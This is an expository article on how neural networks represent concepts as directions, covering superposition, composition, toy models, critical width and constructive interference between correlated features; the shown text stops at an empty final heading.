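# How neural networks represent new concepts as combinations of existing directions

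## Concepts as directions, and two ways of sharing them

An artificial neural network processes its input, such as an image or a sentence, in a series of steps called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers and passes it to the next. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained networks, often find traces in these lists of concepts a person can name, such as a photograph containing a dog or a sentence being in French. They also have reason to think that a network represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list. A network could leave out the extra concepts, fit them in among the others, or express a new concept through concepts it already has, roughly as a person with no word for zebras can say "striped horse".

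### Activations, features and directions

For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called its *activation vector*, written h. The layer's *width*, written m, is how many numbers the list contains, and it ranges from a few hundred in small language models to many thousands in large ones. It helps to picture h as an arrow in a space with m dimensions. We can draw the arrow only when m is 2 or 3, but the same rules hold at any width.

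A *concept* is a property of the input that a person can name, such as "mentions a dog" or "is red". A *feature* is a property of the input whose value the activations carry. A network may have no feature for an ordinary concept, and it may have features that nobody has words for. A more precise definition of a feature has been hard to find. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper that gave the field much of its present vocabulary. They wrote with one of these in mind, which defines features as the properties that get their own neurons in a sufficiently large model, but they warned against settling on any definition too early.

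On their picture each feature i has a fixed *direction* in activation space, a vector w_i, and a value f_i that gives how strongly the feature is present in the current input. The activation is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its value:

$$h = \sum_i f_i w_i$$

For a picture of a red ball, the values for "red" and "ball" are well above zero, nearly all other values are zero, and h is roughly the "red" direction plus the "ball" direction. Combining the directions is simple addition, but detecting a ball from raw pixels can take many layers of non-linear computation. In real networks, the formula is also approximate, because known features don't account for all of h.

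Most values are zero on any one input, a property called *sparsity*. In a paragraph about tax law, for example, the values for dogs, volcanoes and the Beatles are zero.

A later layer reads a feature by taking a weighted sum of the entries of h. This is a *linear readout*, and researchers call it a linear probe when they fit the weights themselves. The obvious choice of weights is the feature's own direction. Suppose m is 2, "cat" points along (1, 0) and "happy" points along (0.6, 0.8). For a text about a happy cat, h is (1.6, 0.8), and the readout along the "cat" direction is 1.6, although the true value is 1. The extra 0.6 is *interference*, a contribution from another active feature whose direction overlaps with the one being read. On a happy text with no cat in it, the same readout gives 0.6.

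Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use the same pair of concepts to show that well-chosen probes can still read both features perfectly when their directions are not at right angles. In the numbers above, the weights (1, −0.75) work as a probe for "cat". They are perpendicular to the "happy" direction, so they return 1 for the happy cat and 0 for the happy text without one. This fails when a third feature, varying independently of these two, takes yet another direction in the same plane. A probe for "cat" would then have to be perpendicular to two different lines at once, and no nonzero vector in a plane can be. Garg and colleagues therefore split the idea of linear features into two claims: that the network writes features into the activations linearly, and that a linear readout can recover them.

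### How much of a network is linear

The claim that networks represent features as directions is called the *linear representation hypothesis*. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found two papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and they complain, with some justification, that these papers do not all mean the same thing by it. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. Smith regarded the weak form as well supported and the strong form as much more speculative, because finding many linear features does little to show that there are no nonlinear ones.

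Later evidence points the same way. Researchers have repeatedly found single directions that predict sentiment, gender, truthfulness or a model's refusal to answer, and moving the activation along one of these directions changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples to the strong form: a recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric shells, language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, and others that lay out numbers along a spiral when they add. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) considers a demanding version of the strong form, in which every feature is a linear, universal and disentangled direction, and calls it "almost certainly false" for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

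How strongly a circle counts against the idea that concepts are directions depends on what one takes the feature to be. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied a small network that adds numbers as on a clock face and represents them as vectors that form circles. They traced the circles to linear features, the sines and cosines of certain angles. Accuracy stayed at 94 per cent when they kept only the directions for those features, and fell to 3 per cent when they removed those directions. So the network has no linear feature for "the number is seven", but the coordinates it uses to add are linear features.

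A similar thing happened with a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to classify stones as black or white were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. Probes trained to classify stones as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent accuracy at the fourth of seven layers. Anyone who had tried only the black-or-white probes would have reported a non-linear representation.

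Lee and colleagues conclude from cases like these that the weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the "some" features the claim covers. They propose dropping the general question and stating the model, layer, feature and data for each claim. A claim should also specify whether the feature can merely be decoded from the layer or whether later computation uses it, since a successful probe establishes only that it can be decoded. The weak form is enough for asking what happens to surplus concepts, as long as it holds for the concepts under study.

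### Thorpe's coloured shapes

There is more than one way to represent many concepts as directions in few dimensions, and a small example from neuroscience shows the difference. The simplest scheme gives each thing its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this a local representation and treated all other schemes as departures from it. Three years later, Simon Thorpe drew up a set of codes for coloured shapes that range from "local" to "distributed". Olah (2023) revisited these codes in an informal note, *Distributed Representations*, and argued that they do not lie on a single scale.

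Four colours and four shapes make sixteen possible objects. A local code represents them with sixteen on-or-off neurons, one per object. This uses many neurons, but it lets a linear readout pick out any collection of objects by putting a positive weight on their neurons and zero on the rest. For example, a later neuron can fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles and white circles. The code can also represent several objects at once, since a red circle next to a blue square switches on two separate neurons.

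Olah warns that a linear probe for "red" would work perfectly on this code by adding up the four neurons for red objects, even though the code has no feature for red. The four neurons are unrelated, and a person just happens to group them together. A concept can therefore be readable as a combination of directions even when the network has no feature for it.

If each colour and each shape instead has its own neuron, eight neurons are enough, and a green square activates "green" and "square". In *composition*, as Olah calls this, the network represents a complex thing by activating several simpler features at once. A linear readout can select everything green, everything square, or, with a threshold high enough to require both features, only green squares. But it can no longer select black circles and white triangles while excluding black triangles and white circles. In any weighted sum over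 these eight neurons, the scores of the black circle and the white triangle have the same total as the scores of the black triangle and the white circle, because each pair adds the weights for black, white, circle and triangle once. No threshold can therefore be below both scores in one pair and above both in the other.

Representing several objects at once is also a problem. A red circle with a blue square activates the same four neurons as a red square with a blue circle. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) describe the general problem in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. A sum of feature directions is a "bag of features" that doesn't record which features belong together, and they ask whether networks have additional structure that records this.

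Four neurons can also represent the sixteen objects, because four on-off units have sixteen patterns, one for each object. This dense code would work equally well for sixteen unrelated things. A linear readout can still single out any one pattern, but under a typical assignment of patterns to objects it cannot select most colours or most shapes. Suppose the patterns 0011 and 1100 stand for red objects and 0101 and 1010 for objects of other colours. Each neuron is on exactly once in each pair, so any weighted sum has the same total for both pairs and cannot separate red from the other colours. The code also cannot represent sets of objects or things in between, such as a purple square with rounded corners. Olah calls this code maximal *superposition* and points out that its basic items are again the sixteen colour-and-shape pairs, with colours and shapes no longer separate features.

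### Why composition and superposition compete

The reason is the number of available patterns, which Olah describes as a volume. With m on-off neurons, there are 2^m patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, there are 2^n combinations, and each needs its own pattern, so n cannot exceed m. Features that combine freely therefore use up one neuron each. If the items never combine, each needs only one pattern, and m neurons can represent 2^m of them, although recovering them requires a non-linear step. Four neurons can represent either four properties that combine freely or sixteen objects that appear one at a time. Both use the same sixteen patterns, so any pattern used for one is unavailable for the other.

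People often say that "distributed representations" let a network both generalise to new combinations of familiar parts and represent more things than it has neurons. Olah argues that the first ability comes from composition and the second from superposition, and that a network can gain more of one only by giving up some of the other. He makes this case in an informal note, using a counting argument about binary neurons, and does not claim to be the first to notice it.

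Sparsity reduces the conflict. Most combinations of features hardly ever occur, so the patterns they would have needed are free for other uses. If at most two of twenty features are active at a time, there is one case with none active, 20 with one and 190 with two, or 211 in total. Eight on-off neurons have 256 patterns, so by this count they could represent all twenty features. If the features combined freely, there would be more than a million cases, and representing them would take at least twenty neurons.

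A layer can have enough patterns to represent its features without a later layer being able to decode them. The width needed depends on the decoder. If k features are active at once, a width proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor, is enough when the decoder can be non-linear. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that decoding every combination with a single linear map requires a width that grows nearly with the square of k.

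Thorpe also described a code of this mixed kind, in which neurons A and B firing together represent "green" and neurons D and E firing together represent "square". The colours share one group of neurons and the shapes share another, so colour and shape can still combine. Each concept corresponds to a direction, such as A plus B for green, and no single neuron has a clear meaning on its own.

Whether features count as sparse depends partly on how we define them. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, an online forum post, gives the example of books in a library. The feature "is in Hindi" is off for most books, while "language" has a value for every book. Models of superposition assume features of the first kind, which implies that the world contains an enormous number of them.

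### Neurons that respond to several things

The mixed code also shows why looking for superposition one neuron at a time is a mistake. Many neurons in trained networks are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The same post mentions one in a vision model that fires for both poetry and dice. When researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons. Superposition would account for this, because if a layer carries more features than it has neurons, some neurons must take part in more than one feature.

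A neuron can look polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer of two neurons carries two features, one along (0.7, 0.7) and the other along (0.7, −0.7). The first neuron rises with both features, so it looks polysemantic. But the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own neuron. Shi and colleagues use a similar rotation to argue that any definition of superposition must refer to directions, not neurons. The definition they adopt, from Prieto and colleagues, requires that each feature's direction overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set, and that a single decoder be able to recover every feature in the set to a stated accuracy.

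Neurons can also look muddled for reasons other than superposition. A network can multiply two numbers x and y using neurons that respond to their sum and their difference. These neurons will puzzle somebody who varies x and y separately, even though the problem is exactly two-dimensional. If two properties nearly always occur together in the data, one neuron may represent a weighted mixture of both. Training can also tangle features by accident, even when the network has ample room to keep them apart. The forum post's author still thinks that superposition causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity seen in practice. That may well be right, but according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. They also cite a finding that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction form a coherent-looking pattern about as often as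 those for a real neuron, which is a reason to be careful when using such patterns as evidence.

### When the layer is full

In the earlier two-neuron layer, "cat" points along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). If a third concept, "invoice", points along (−0.6, 0.8), its direction is exactly the direction for "happy" minus 1.2 times the direction for "cat", even though the concept of an invoice has nothing to do with happiness or cats.

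The same holds at any width. If a layer of width m has m directions in use, and none is a linear combination of the others, they span the layer, so any vector in it is a weighted sum of them. This is *saturation*, where no remaining direction is perpendicular to all those in use. Every new concept's direction is then a linear combination of existing ones, as is any vector of random numbers. The statement "the network represents the new concept as a combination of existing directions" is therefore true whatever the network has learned, so it cannot count as a finding.

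Describing a new concept as a combination of existing directions is informative only if the combination uses few of them. In a layer 1,000 wide, 1,000 independent directions can reproduce any vector, whereas a close match from three or four needs explaining. Using few directions matters even more because a network may use many more directions than the layer has dimensions. The same vector can then be written as infinitely many combinations, and the choice between them is arbitrary unless short ones are required.

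The weights also have to make sense, which is best taken to mean that one can predict them without relying on the fit. For example, Shi and colleagues recount a result by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues about words with several meanings. Under a particular statistical model of how text is generated, such a word's vector is approximately the sum of one vector per meaning, weighted by how often the word has that meaning. One could estimate those weights from a corpus without looking at the vectors. By contrast, one would have no reason apart from the fit to represent an invoice as "happy" minus 1.2 times "cat".

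With this in hand, three things can happen to a concept that finds no free direction waiting for it.

The network may *drop* a concept, which means that the concept's direction has length zero and its presence makes no difference to h. A probe may still detect the concept better than chance, because concepts tend to occur together. For example, if a layer has dropped "sledge" but kept "snow", a probe can use "snow" to guess fairly well whether a sledge is present.

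The network may *pack* a new concept by giving it its own direction, which overlaps as little as possible with the others. A space of m dimensions has room for only m exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with m. In toy models trained on sparse features, the surplus features get these nearly perpendicular directions. If the existing directions already span the layer's space, a packed direction is still a combination of them, as any direction in that space is. But the combination has many terms, and we can't learn anything about the concept from their weights.

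Alternatively, the network may *blend* the concept, giving it a direction that combines the directions of a few related concepts, with weights that reflect how the concepts are related. For example, the direction for "zebra" might combine a good deal of "horse" and "striped" with a little "Africa". The literature has no settled name for this outcome. The term *conceptual blending* has a different meaning in research on creativity. *Deep Convolutional Networks as Models of Generalization and Blending Within Visual Creativity* (2016) describes it as a proposed cognitive mechanism that forms new concepts by integrating existing conceptual spaces.

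Real cases will often fall in between. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress and then restore lists of the words that occur in Wikipedia passages. The word "Beatles" is too rare in these passages to get a nearly independent dimension. The network restores almost nothing of it when given that word alone, but recovers more than half of the variance in whether "Beatles" is present when given the whole passage, which includes related words. The word therefore looks blended in context, even though it looks dropped when tested alone. Likewise, a new concept's direction may be mostly a mixture of related concepts, with a small component specific to the new concept, and a later layer might rely on that component.

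The leftover matters because a pure blend can confuse inputs that a packed concept would mostly keep distinct. If "zebra" is only "horse" plus "striped", then a photograph of a horse beside a man in a striped shirt can produce the same activation h as a photograph of a zebra, and no decoder, linear or otherwise, can separate two inputs with the same h. This does little harm if striped shirts rarely appear next to horses, so whether blending works well depends on which concepts occur together in the data.

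Blending is also hard to distinguish from composition. A network that has learned nothing about zebras as such will still activate "horse" and "striped" when shown one, and the resulting vector may be the same one that a blended "zebra" feature would produce. Telling the two apart requires evidence beyond the activation itself that the network treats the combination as a unit, such as weights that differ from those of plain addition, or a later layer that responds to the combination but to neither part alone.

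## What happens to concepts beyond the number of dimensions

Nobody has a complete list of the features a trained language model represents, so it is hard to tell whether the model drops, packs or blends its surplus concepts. Researchers therefore study small networks trained on artificial data whose features they choose. In the simplest data, the features are independent, so knowing whether one is active gives no information about the others. Real concepts are rarely independent, and features that tend to occur together behave differently, but using independent features lets researchers isolate the effect of having too few dimensions.

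### The toy model of superposition

Most of this work uses a network that Elhage and colleagues introduced. Its input is a list of n feature values, f_1 to f_n. Each value is zero with a fixed probability and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W with one column per feature compresses the list into a layer of width m, where m is smaller than n. Column i of W is the direction w_i, so the activation vector h is the familiar weighted sum of directions. The network then tries to restore every value from h:

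$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

Here w_i · h is the readout along the feature's own direction, and b_i is an adjustable constant called the bias. The ReLU function leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts W and the biases to make the average reconstruction loss as small as possible:

$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2$$

The importance I_i sets how much an error on feature i counts.

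Without the ReLU, a network with m dimensions represents the m most important features at right angles to each other and drops the rest. Once a purely linear network is using all m dimensions, representing another feature lowers the loss by letting the network restore that feature's value, but interference raises the loss by at least as much.

With a ReLU, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with a two-dimensional layer on five features of differing importance. When all five features were always active, the network represented the two most important and dropped the other three, much as a linear network would. When the features were sparse enough, it represented all five. If the five are equally important and each is active on 5 per cent of inputs, their directions form a regular pentagon.

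The pentagon works because most of its interference is harmless. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31, while non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart and have a dot product of −0.81. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the five readouts are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU turns both negative readouts into zero, which is correct because those features are inactive. A slightly negative bias reduces the two positive errors. It also lowers the active feature's readout, and the network compensates by making the directions slightly longer.

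This fails when several features are active at once, because their contributions mix. If each of the five features is active on 5 per cent of inputs, two or more are active together on only about 2 per cent. Of the inputs with any active feature, nine in ten have only one.

In an even smaller example from Shi and colleagues, two features share a single dimension, one pointing in the positive direction and the other in the negative. Each has the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The ReLU decoder is right unless both are active, in which case they cancel and it reads both as absent. The expected squared error is therefore 2p², compared with p for storing one feature perfectly and always reading the other as zero. For p = 0.01, these errors are 0.0002 and 0.01. A linear decoder does much worse on the shared dimension, explaining at most half of each feature's variance, however rare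 the features are.

A network can still drop an independent feature that is too rare or too unimportant. Elhage and colleagues made one of the pentagon's five features progressively rarer. At first the other four directions moved towards it. Then the pentagon abruptly collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions, and the fifth feature's direction shrank to zero. Each remaining feature now interfered only with its opposite, which reduced the loss more than reconstructing such a rare feature would have.

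### How much of a dimension a feature gets

Five features in two dimensions have two fifths of a dimension each on average, and one can also calculate a share for each feature separately. Shi and colleagues call this share the *feature capacity*:

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

The sum in the denominator includes the feature itself, so a feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of exactly 1. Overlap with other features lowers a feature's capacity. In a pentagon of unit vectors, each feature's overlap with itself contributes 1 to the denominator. Its two neighbours contribute 0.31² each, or about 0.19 together, and the two farther features contribute 0.81² each, or about 1.31 together. The denominator is therefore 2.5 and the capacity is 1/2.5, or 0.4. The five capacities add up to 2, which is the width of the layer. In any layer, the capacities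 can add up to at most the width.

Elhage and colleagues used the same quantity under the name "feature dimensionality" and calculated it for a model with 400 identical features and 30 dimensions. As they varied the sparsity, the values clustered at certain fractions. Many features had a capacity of 1/2, because the network arranged them in opposite pairs. Others had 2/3, from triangles, or 3/4, from tetrahedra. These shapes tended to lie at right angles to one another, so a feature interfered only with the others in its own shape. The arrangements resemble solutions to a classic problem in which electrons on a sphere repel each other and settle as far apart as possible. The researchers suspected that the geometry was partly a peculiarity of their model. Their suspicion seems right, since Shi and colleagues report that a toy model with a different loss forms one large shared block where the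 ReLU model forms small shapes.

Adam Scherlis and colleagues developed that other model, which shows when sharing dimensions is worthwhile. As Shi and colleagues recount, the most important features get a dimension each, the least important are dropped, and those in between can share. Sharing is optimal only if the features' values are heavy-tailed, with a kurtosis above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a value's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. An on-or-off feature has a kurtosis of 1 if it is active on half of inputs, and about 98 if it is active on 1 per cent. Sparse features therefore easily pass the threshold, although the exact threshold is specific to this model.

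Capacity describes only the geometry of the directions, so it doesn't guarantee that a decoder can recover the values. Three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other have a capacity of 2/3 each. If exactly one feature is active, the ReLU decoder recovers it perfectly. But if all three are active with the same value, their directions sum to zero, and the activation vector is the same as when no feature is active.

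### From partial to full representation

A language model may need far more than five or even 400 features. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the toy model with 10,000 features, all equally important and equally frequent. Each feature had a 0.5 per cent chance of being active, so an average input had 50 active features. Active values ranged from 0 to 2. The features' directions started out random and equally long. The researchers repeated the training at many widths and measured the final length of each feature's direction.

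At small widths, some features' directions had almost vanished, while the rest had substantial and nearly equal lengths. Because all 10,000 features had the same statistics, neither meaning nor frequency can explain which ones the network dropped. That must have depended on the random starting directions and the random training data.

As the width grew, the network represented more features until it represented all of them. Guo and colleagues call these regimes *partial* and *full representation*, and they call the width at which the two groups merge into one the *critical width*, m\*. They count represented features with a formula that gives k if k directions have the same length and the rest are zero. The fraction of features represented rises to 1 without a jump, so this is a continuous phase transition. This is compatible with the sudden collapse of the pentagon because the length of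 any one feature's direction is either close to zero or substantial, with little in between, while the proportion of 10,000 features in each group can change smoothly.

A network uses superposition even when it is much too narrow to represent every feature. At every width Guo and colleagues tested for this setting, the network represented more features than it had dimensions. Without superposition, it would have given one dimension each to as many features as it could and dropped the others. The number of features per dimension was highest around the transition.

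For sparse, independent features, using exactly one dimension per feature is never the best arrangement. Suppose a network has given its m dimensions to m features and dropped the rest. It can then add a dropped feature by pointing it in the direction opposite to an existing one. The benefit is proportional to the probability p that the new feature is active, while the harm arises only when both features are active, which has probability p². With the values in this experiment, the benefit is about 200 times the harm.

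### Why the critical width is where it is

However, when the network reads out each additional feature, it also picks up interference from the other active features. In a large set of well-spread directions, the squared overlap of two directions averages about 1/m, where m is the layer's width, so wider layers have less interference. If the network drops a feature instead, it loses that feature's value entirely, and the resulting error does not depend on the width.

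Guo and colleagues derived approximate formulas for both errors. Write E for the average number of active features. With E = 50 and n = 10,000, a dropped feature contributes an average squared error of about 0.0067 at any width. If the network represents all features, each one contributes about 0.88/m, so the two errors are equal at a width of roughly 133. Full representation pays only at about twice this width, because each additional feature also creates interference for those already there. In general, the critical width grows as

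$$m^* \sim E \,\ln\frac{n}{E}$$

For this experiment, 50 × ln 200 is about 265, which is an estimate up to a constant factor. The plots of fully represented models at this setting begin at a width of 350, so 265 is about the right size and perhaps somewhat low. The constant is not reliable. The approximate formula predicts that the critical width rises when the strength of active features varies more, but in the trained models it fell.

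A few hundred dimensions can be enough for 10,000 independent features. If 50 are active at once, the estimated requirement is 265 dimensions. The number of features active at once matters more than the total number. Doubling the number active to 100 raises the estimate to about 460, while increasing the total tenfold to 100,000, with 50 active, raises it to only about 380.

Well below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features. The loss is proportional to the number of active features, and adding dimensions reduces it only slowly. Well above the critical width, all of the loss comes from interference. It is then inversely proportional to the width m and grows roughly with the square of the number of active features.

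Real concepts differ greatly in frequency, so Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with some features more frequent than others. In the version they examined most closely, the most frequent feature was about five times as common as the average one. When the layer was too narrow to represent every feature, the network was more likely to represent the frequent ones. The critical width rose because the rarest features contribute so little to the loss that the network represents them only when the layer is wide. The overall loss fell, however, because frequent features took up more of the available dimensions and so had less interference, which helped on more inputs than it hurt. The accompanying theory explains the direction of these changes, but its assumptions are too restrictive to predict their size in this experiment.

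Some indirect evidence points to the same pattern in language models. Guo and colleagues cite work by Nilesh Sarkar and Dawar Jyoti Deka on small models trained to imitate a larger language model. When the small models were narrower than a critical width of the same form, E log(n/E), their loss plateaued, which Sarkar and Deka attributed to dropped features. This fits the toy model, although nobody can directly count a language model's features to check E and n. Guo and colleagues also assume that features are linear, and they leave open whether the transition occurs with other architectures and losses.

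### How the required width depends on the decoder

The estimate of a few hundred dimensions holds for a decoder that is allowed small or rare mistakes. If a single linear readout has to work for every combination of k active features, the required width grows nearly quadratically with k, because interference can add up. Suppose each readout may be off by at most ε. In the worst case, all k active features push a readout in the same direction, so each overlap must be smaller than ε/k. Random directions in a layer of width m typically overlap by about 1/√m, so m has to be about k²/ε². Keeping even the largest overlap among all pairs small enough adds a logarithmic factor.

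Choosing better directions hardly helps. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that the nearly quadratic growth remains even if the readouts use different directions from those the network uses to write the features. If the layer is too narrow, some readout overlaps by more than ε/k with at least 2k other features, and at least k of those overlaps have the same sign. When only k of the features with same-sign overlaps are active, the readout's error exceeds ε. For on-or-off features, the same growth applies to a readout with a bias and a ReLU.

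The toy model represents all its features at a width of about E ln(n/E), using a decoder that is exactly a linear readout with a bias and a ReLU. This is consistent with the quadratic bound because the two results set different standards. The quadratic bound requires success on every combination of active features, including the worst one. The toy model minimises its average error on random inputs, where positive and negative interference largely cancel and the sum of k small random contributions grows only with √k.

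*High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) turns this cancellation into a guarantee. If all n directions are drawn at random, then for any set of k active features fixed in advance, a linear readout recovers every feature's value to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, when the width is at least about (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ). This width grows linearly with k. For 50 active features out of 10,000, an error of at most one half and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the formula gives about 5,800 dimensions. The standard construction for the worst case gives about 460,000, far more than the 10,000 needed to give each feature its own dimension.

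The 5,800 is still far above the toy model's few hundred because all 10,000 readouts have to be accurate at once, while the toy model allows scattered errors. The guarantee also applies to randomly drawn directions. Once a network's directions are fixed, the readouts may still be inaccurate for some combinations of features, and those combinations may matter in real data.

A decoder that makes fuller use of sparsity can recover every combination of active features at a small width. This is the subject of *compressed sensing*, a branch of mathematics about recovering a long but mostly zero list of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. Many lists of feature values would produce the same h, so one standard method chooses the list whose absolute values have the smallest sum, which favours lists with few non-zero entries. If the directions are suitable, as random ones usually are, this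 method recovers all values exactly at a width proportional to k log(n/k).

| Decoder | Width required, up to constants | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|
| One linear readout | Between (k²/log k) log(n/k) and k² log n | Small error for every combination of k active features (*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*) |
| One linear readout | k log n is enough | Small error with high probability for any given combination, with random directions (Vompa) |
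| Compressed sensing | k log(n/k) is enough | Exact recovery for every combination, with suitable directions |
| Linear readout with bias and ReLU | E log(n/E) | Average error low enough that training keeps every feature (Guo and colleagues) |

Compressed sensing has to solve an optimisation problem for each input, which a single network layer cannot do. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out an iterative decoding procedure of this general kind over several layers, but the proof does not show that trained transformers do so. If they do, a layer could hold features that later layers use but that a linear probe recovers poorly, and a researcher relying on such probes would wrongly conclude that the network had dropped them.

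### More classes than dimensions

When a classifier gives each image exactly one label, only one class is active at a time, which is an extreme case of sparsity. Two dimensions are then enough for any number of classes. We can space the class directions evenly around a circle and have the classifier choose the class with the highest readout. If an image's activation points along the direction of its class, that class always has the highest readout, because a unit vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any other unit vector.

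Adding classes to the circle shrinks the margin between the readout of the right class and the next highest readout. With five classes, the right class has a readout of 1 and its neighbours have 0.31, which leaves a margin of 0.69. With 100 classes, the margin is only 0.002, so a very small disturbance could change the answer. A wider layer has room for larger margins, but a layer can have more classes than dimensions without losing any of them.

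Late in training, classifiers with enough dimensions often approach a pattern called *neural collapse*, in which the activations for each class gather around a single point and these points are equally far apart. In m dimensions, at most m + 1 points can be equally far apart. With more than m + 1 classes, some pairs must be closer together than others, which raises the question of whether the closer pairs are related in meaning.

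A shortage of dimensions alone gives no reason to expect a network to place related concepts near each other. Suppose all classes are equally common and the earlier layers are flexible enough to move the activations for each class wherever training requires. Swapping the positions of two classes then leaves the loss unchanged, so an arrangement that puts "wolf" next to "husky" is no better than one that puts "wolf" next to "teapot". This argument leaves out similarities between images. A real classifier may well place wolves near huskies because the pictures look alike and the earlier layers cannot fully separate them.

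### Short combinations without meaning

Trained toy models also contain short combinations that are as meaningless as the earlier one for "invoice". If the pentagon's directions are numbered in order around the circle, the third equals 0.62 times the second, minus the first. In an opposite pair, one direction is minus the other. The features are independent by construction, but a researcher who found an opposite pair in a real network and knew only the directions might take one feature for the negation of the other.

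In large models the arrangement looks even less like blending. Guo and colleagues trained a version of their model in which all directions had to have the same length but could otherwise move freely. The average squared overlap was at the theoretical minimum, so the network had spread its features about as evenly as the space allows. In another version, they fixed the directions at their random initial values and trained only one shared length and one shared bias. This model's loss followed the same trend as the width increased. If random directions work nearly as well, the weights that express one direction as a combination of others cannot carry much information about what the features mean.

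A network normally either drops an independent feature or packs it, but it can also merge two features. Shi and colleagues relay a calculation by Tom McGrath for two features in one dimension and a decoder without a bias. If both features are important and often active, the best solution can be to write both along the same direction with about equal lengths. The activation then holds their sum, each readout returns the average of the two values, and no decoder can recover which feature was active. As in a blend, one direction serves two features, but the network merges them only because both are important and common, and it would do the same with any other two features of equal importance and frequency.

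If all features are equally frequent, equally important and independent, exchanging any two of them doesn't change the data's statistics. So for every solution that places feature 1 opposite feature 2, the model has an equally good one that places it opposite feature 3. Differences in frequency or importance break this symmetry, but they affect only which features the network keeps and how much room each one gets. Because the features are still independent, nothing in the data favors building the direction for "zebra" out of "horse" and "striped" rather than out of "invoice" and "volcano".

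## Why concepts that occur together share directions

Concepts in real data are correlated. A passage that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas, and a photograph of a saddle usually has a horse in it. A network can benefit from representing related concepts in similar directions, because interference from a feature that tends to be active at the same time can push a readout towards the right value. Prieto and colleagues call this *constructive interference*, and much of the evidence for it comes from their experiments.

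### Cats, dogs and pets

Their analysis starts from the toy model's readout, which has two parts besides the bias:

$$\hat f_i = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j}_{\text{interference}} + b_i\Big)$$

Here σ is the ReLU, or the identity if the network is linear. The signal is what the feature contributes to its own readout, and the interference is what all other features contribute. If the features are independent, the interference on feature i is independent of f_i. The network then has to keep the interference small or filter it out, and feature i needs a direction of about unit length for the signal alone to match f_i. If the interference rises and falls with f_i, the direction can be shorter, because the other features contribute the rest of f_i.

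Suppose a network sees photographs in which the only pets are cats and dogs, and three features count the cats, the dogs and the pets. Their values are a, b and a + b. The layer has two dimensions, and the network is a linear *autoencoder*, which means that it compresses its input into the layer and then restores it, in this case without a ReLU. If a and b vary separately, the best arrangement has these dot products between the directions for cats, dogs and pets, in that order:

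$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & -1/3 & 1/3 \\ -1/3 & 2/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

A photograph of two cats and a dog has the values 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 3 for "pet". The signal for "cat" is two thirds of 2, or 1.33. The dog contributes −0.33 and the three pets contribute 1, so the readout is exactly 2. The same calculation gives 1 for dogs and 3 for pets, and it is correct for every photograph in which the number of pets equals the number of cats plus dogs. In these photographs, the interference on each feature is one third of the feature's value, which supplies the third missing from the signal.

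The directions for "cat" and "dog" are 120 degrees apart, and the "pet" direction lies halfway between them and is exactly their sum. This is a clean blend because it has only two terms, both related to "pet", and anyone who knew the rule about pets could have predicted the weights without looking at the network. But "cat" can equally be written as "pet" minus "dog", and nothing in the layer shows that "pet" is the new concept.

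We need the data as well as the directions to tell that this is a blend. If we reverse the "pet" direction, all three directions are 120 degrees apart, as they are when toy models pack independent features into a triangle, where short combinations of directions mean nothing.

"Constructive" describes the total interference on a feature, and a single pair of features can still interfere destructively. In the photograph above, the dog lowers the readout for "cat" to its correct value. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) propose a measure for pairs that multiplies the overlap of two directions by the average product of their activations. The measure is zero if the two features are never active together, however large the overlap. They call a pair constructive when the measure is positive, but warn that the sign does not by itself show whether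 the pair makes reconstruction better or worse. For example, cats and dogs interfere destructively by this measure if some photographs contain both, even though the reconstruction is perfect.

### When the rule fails

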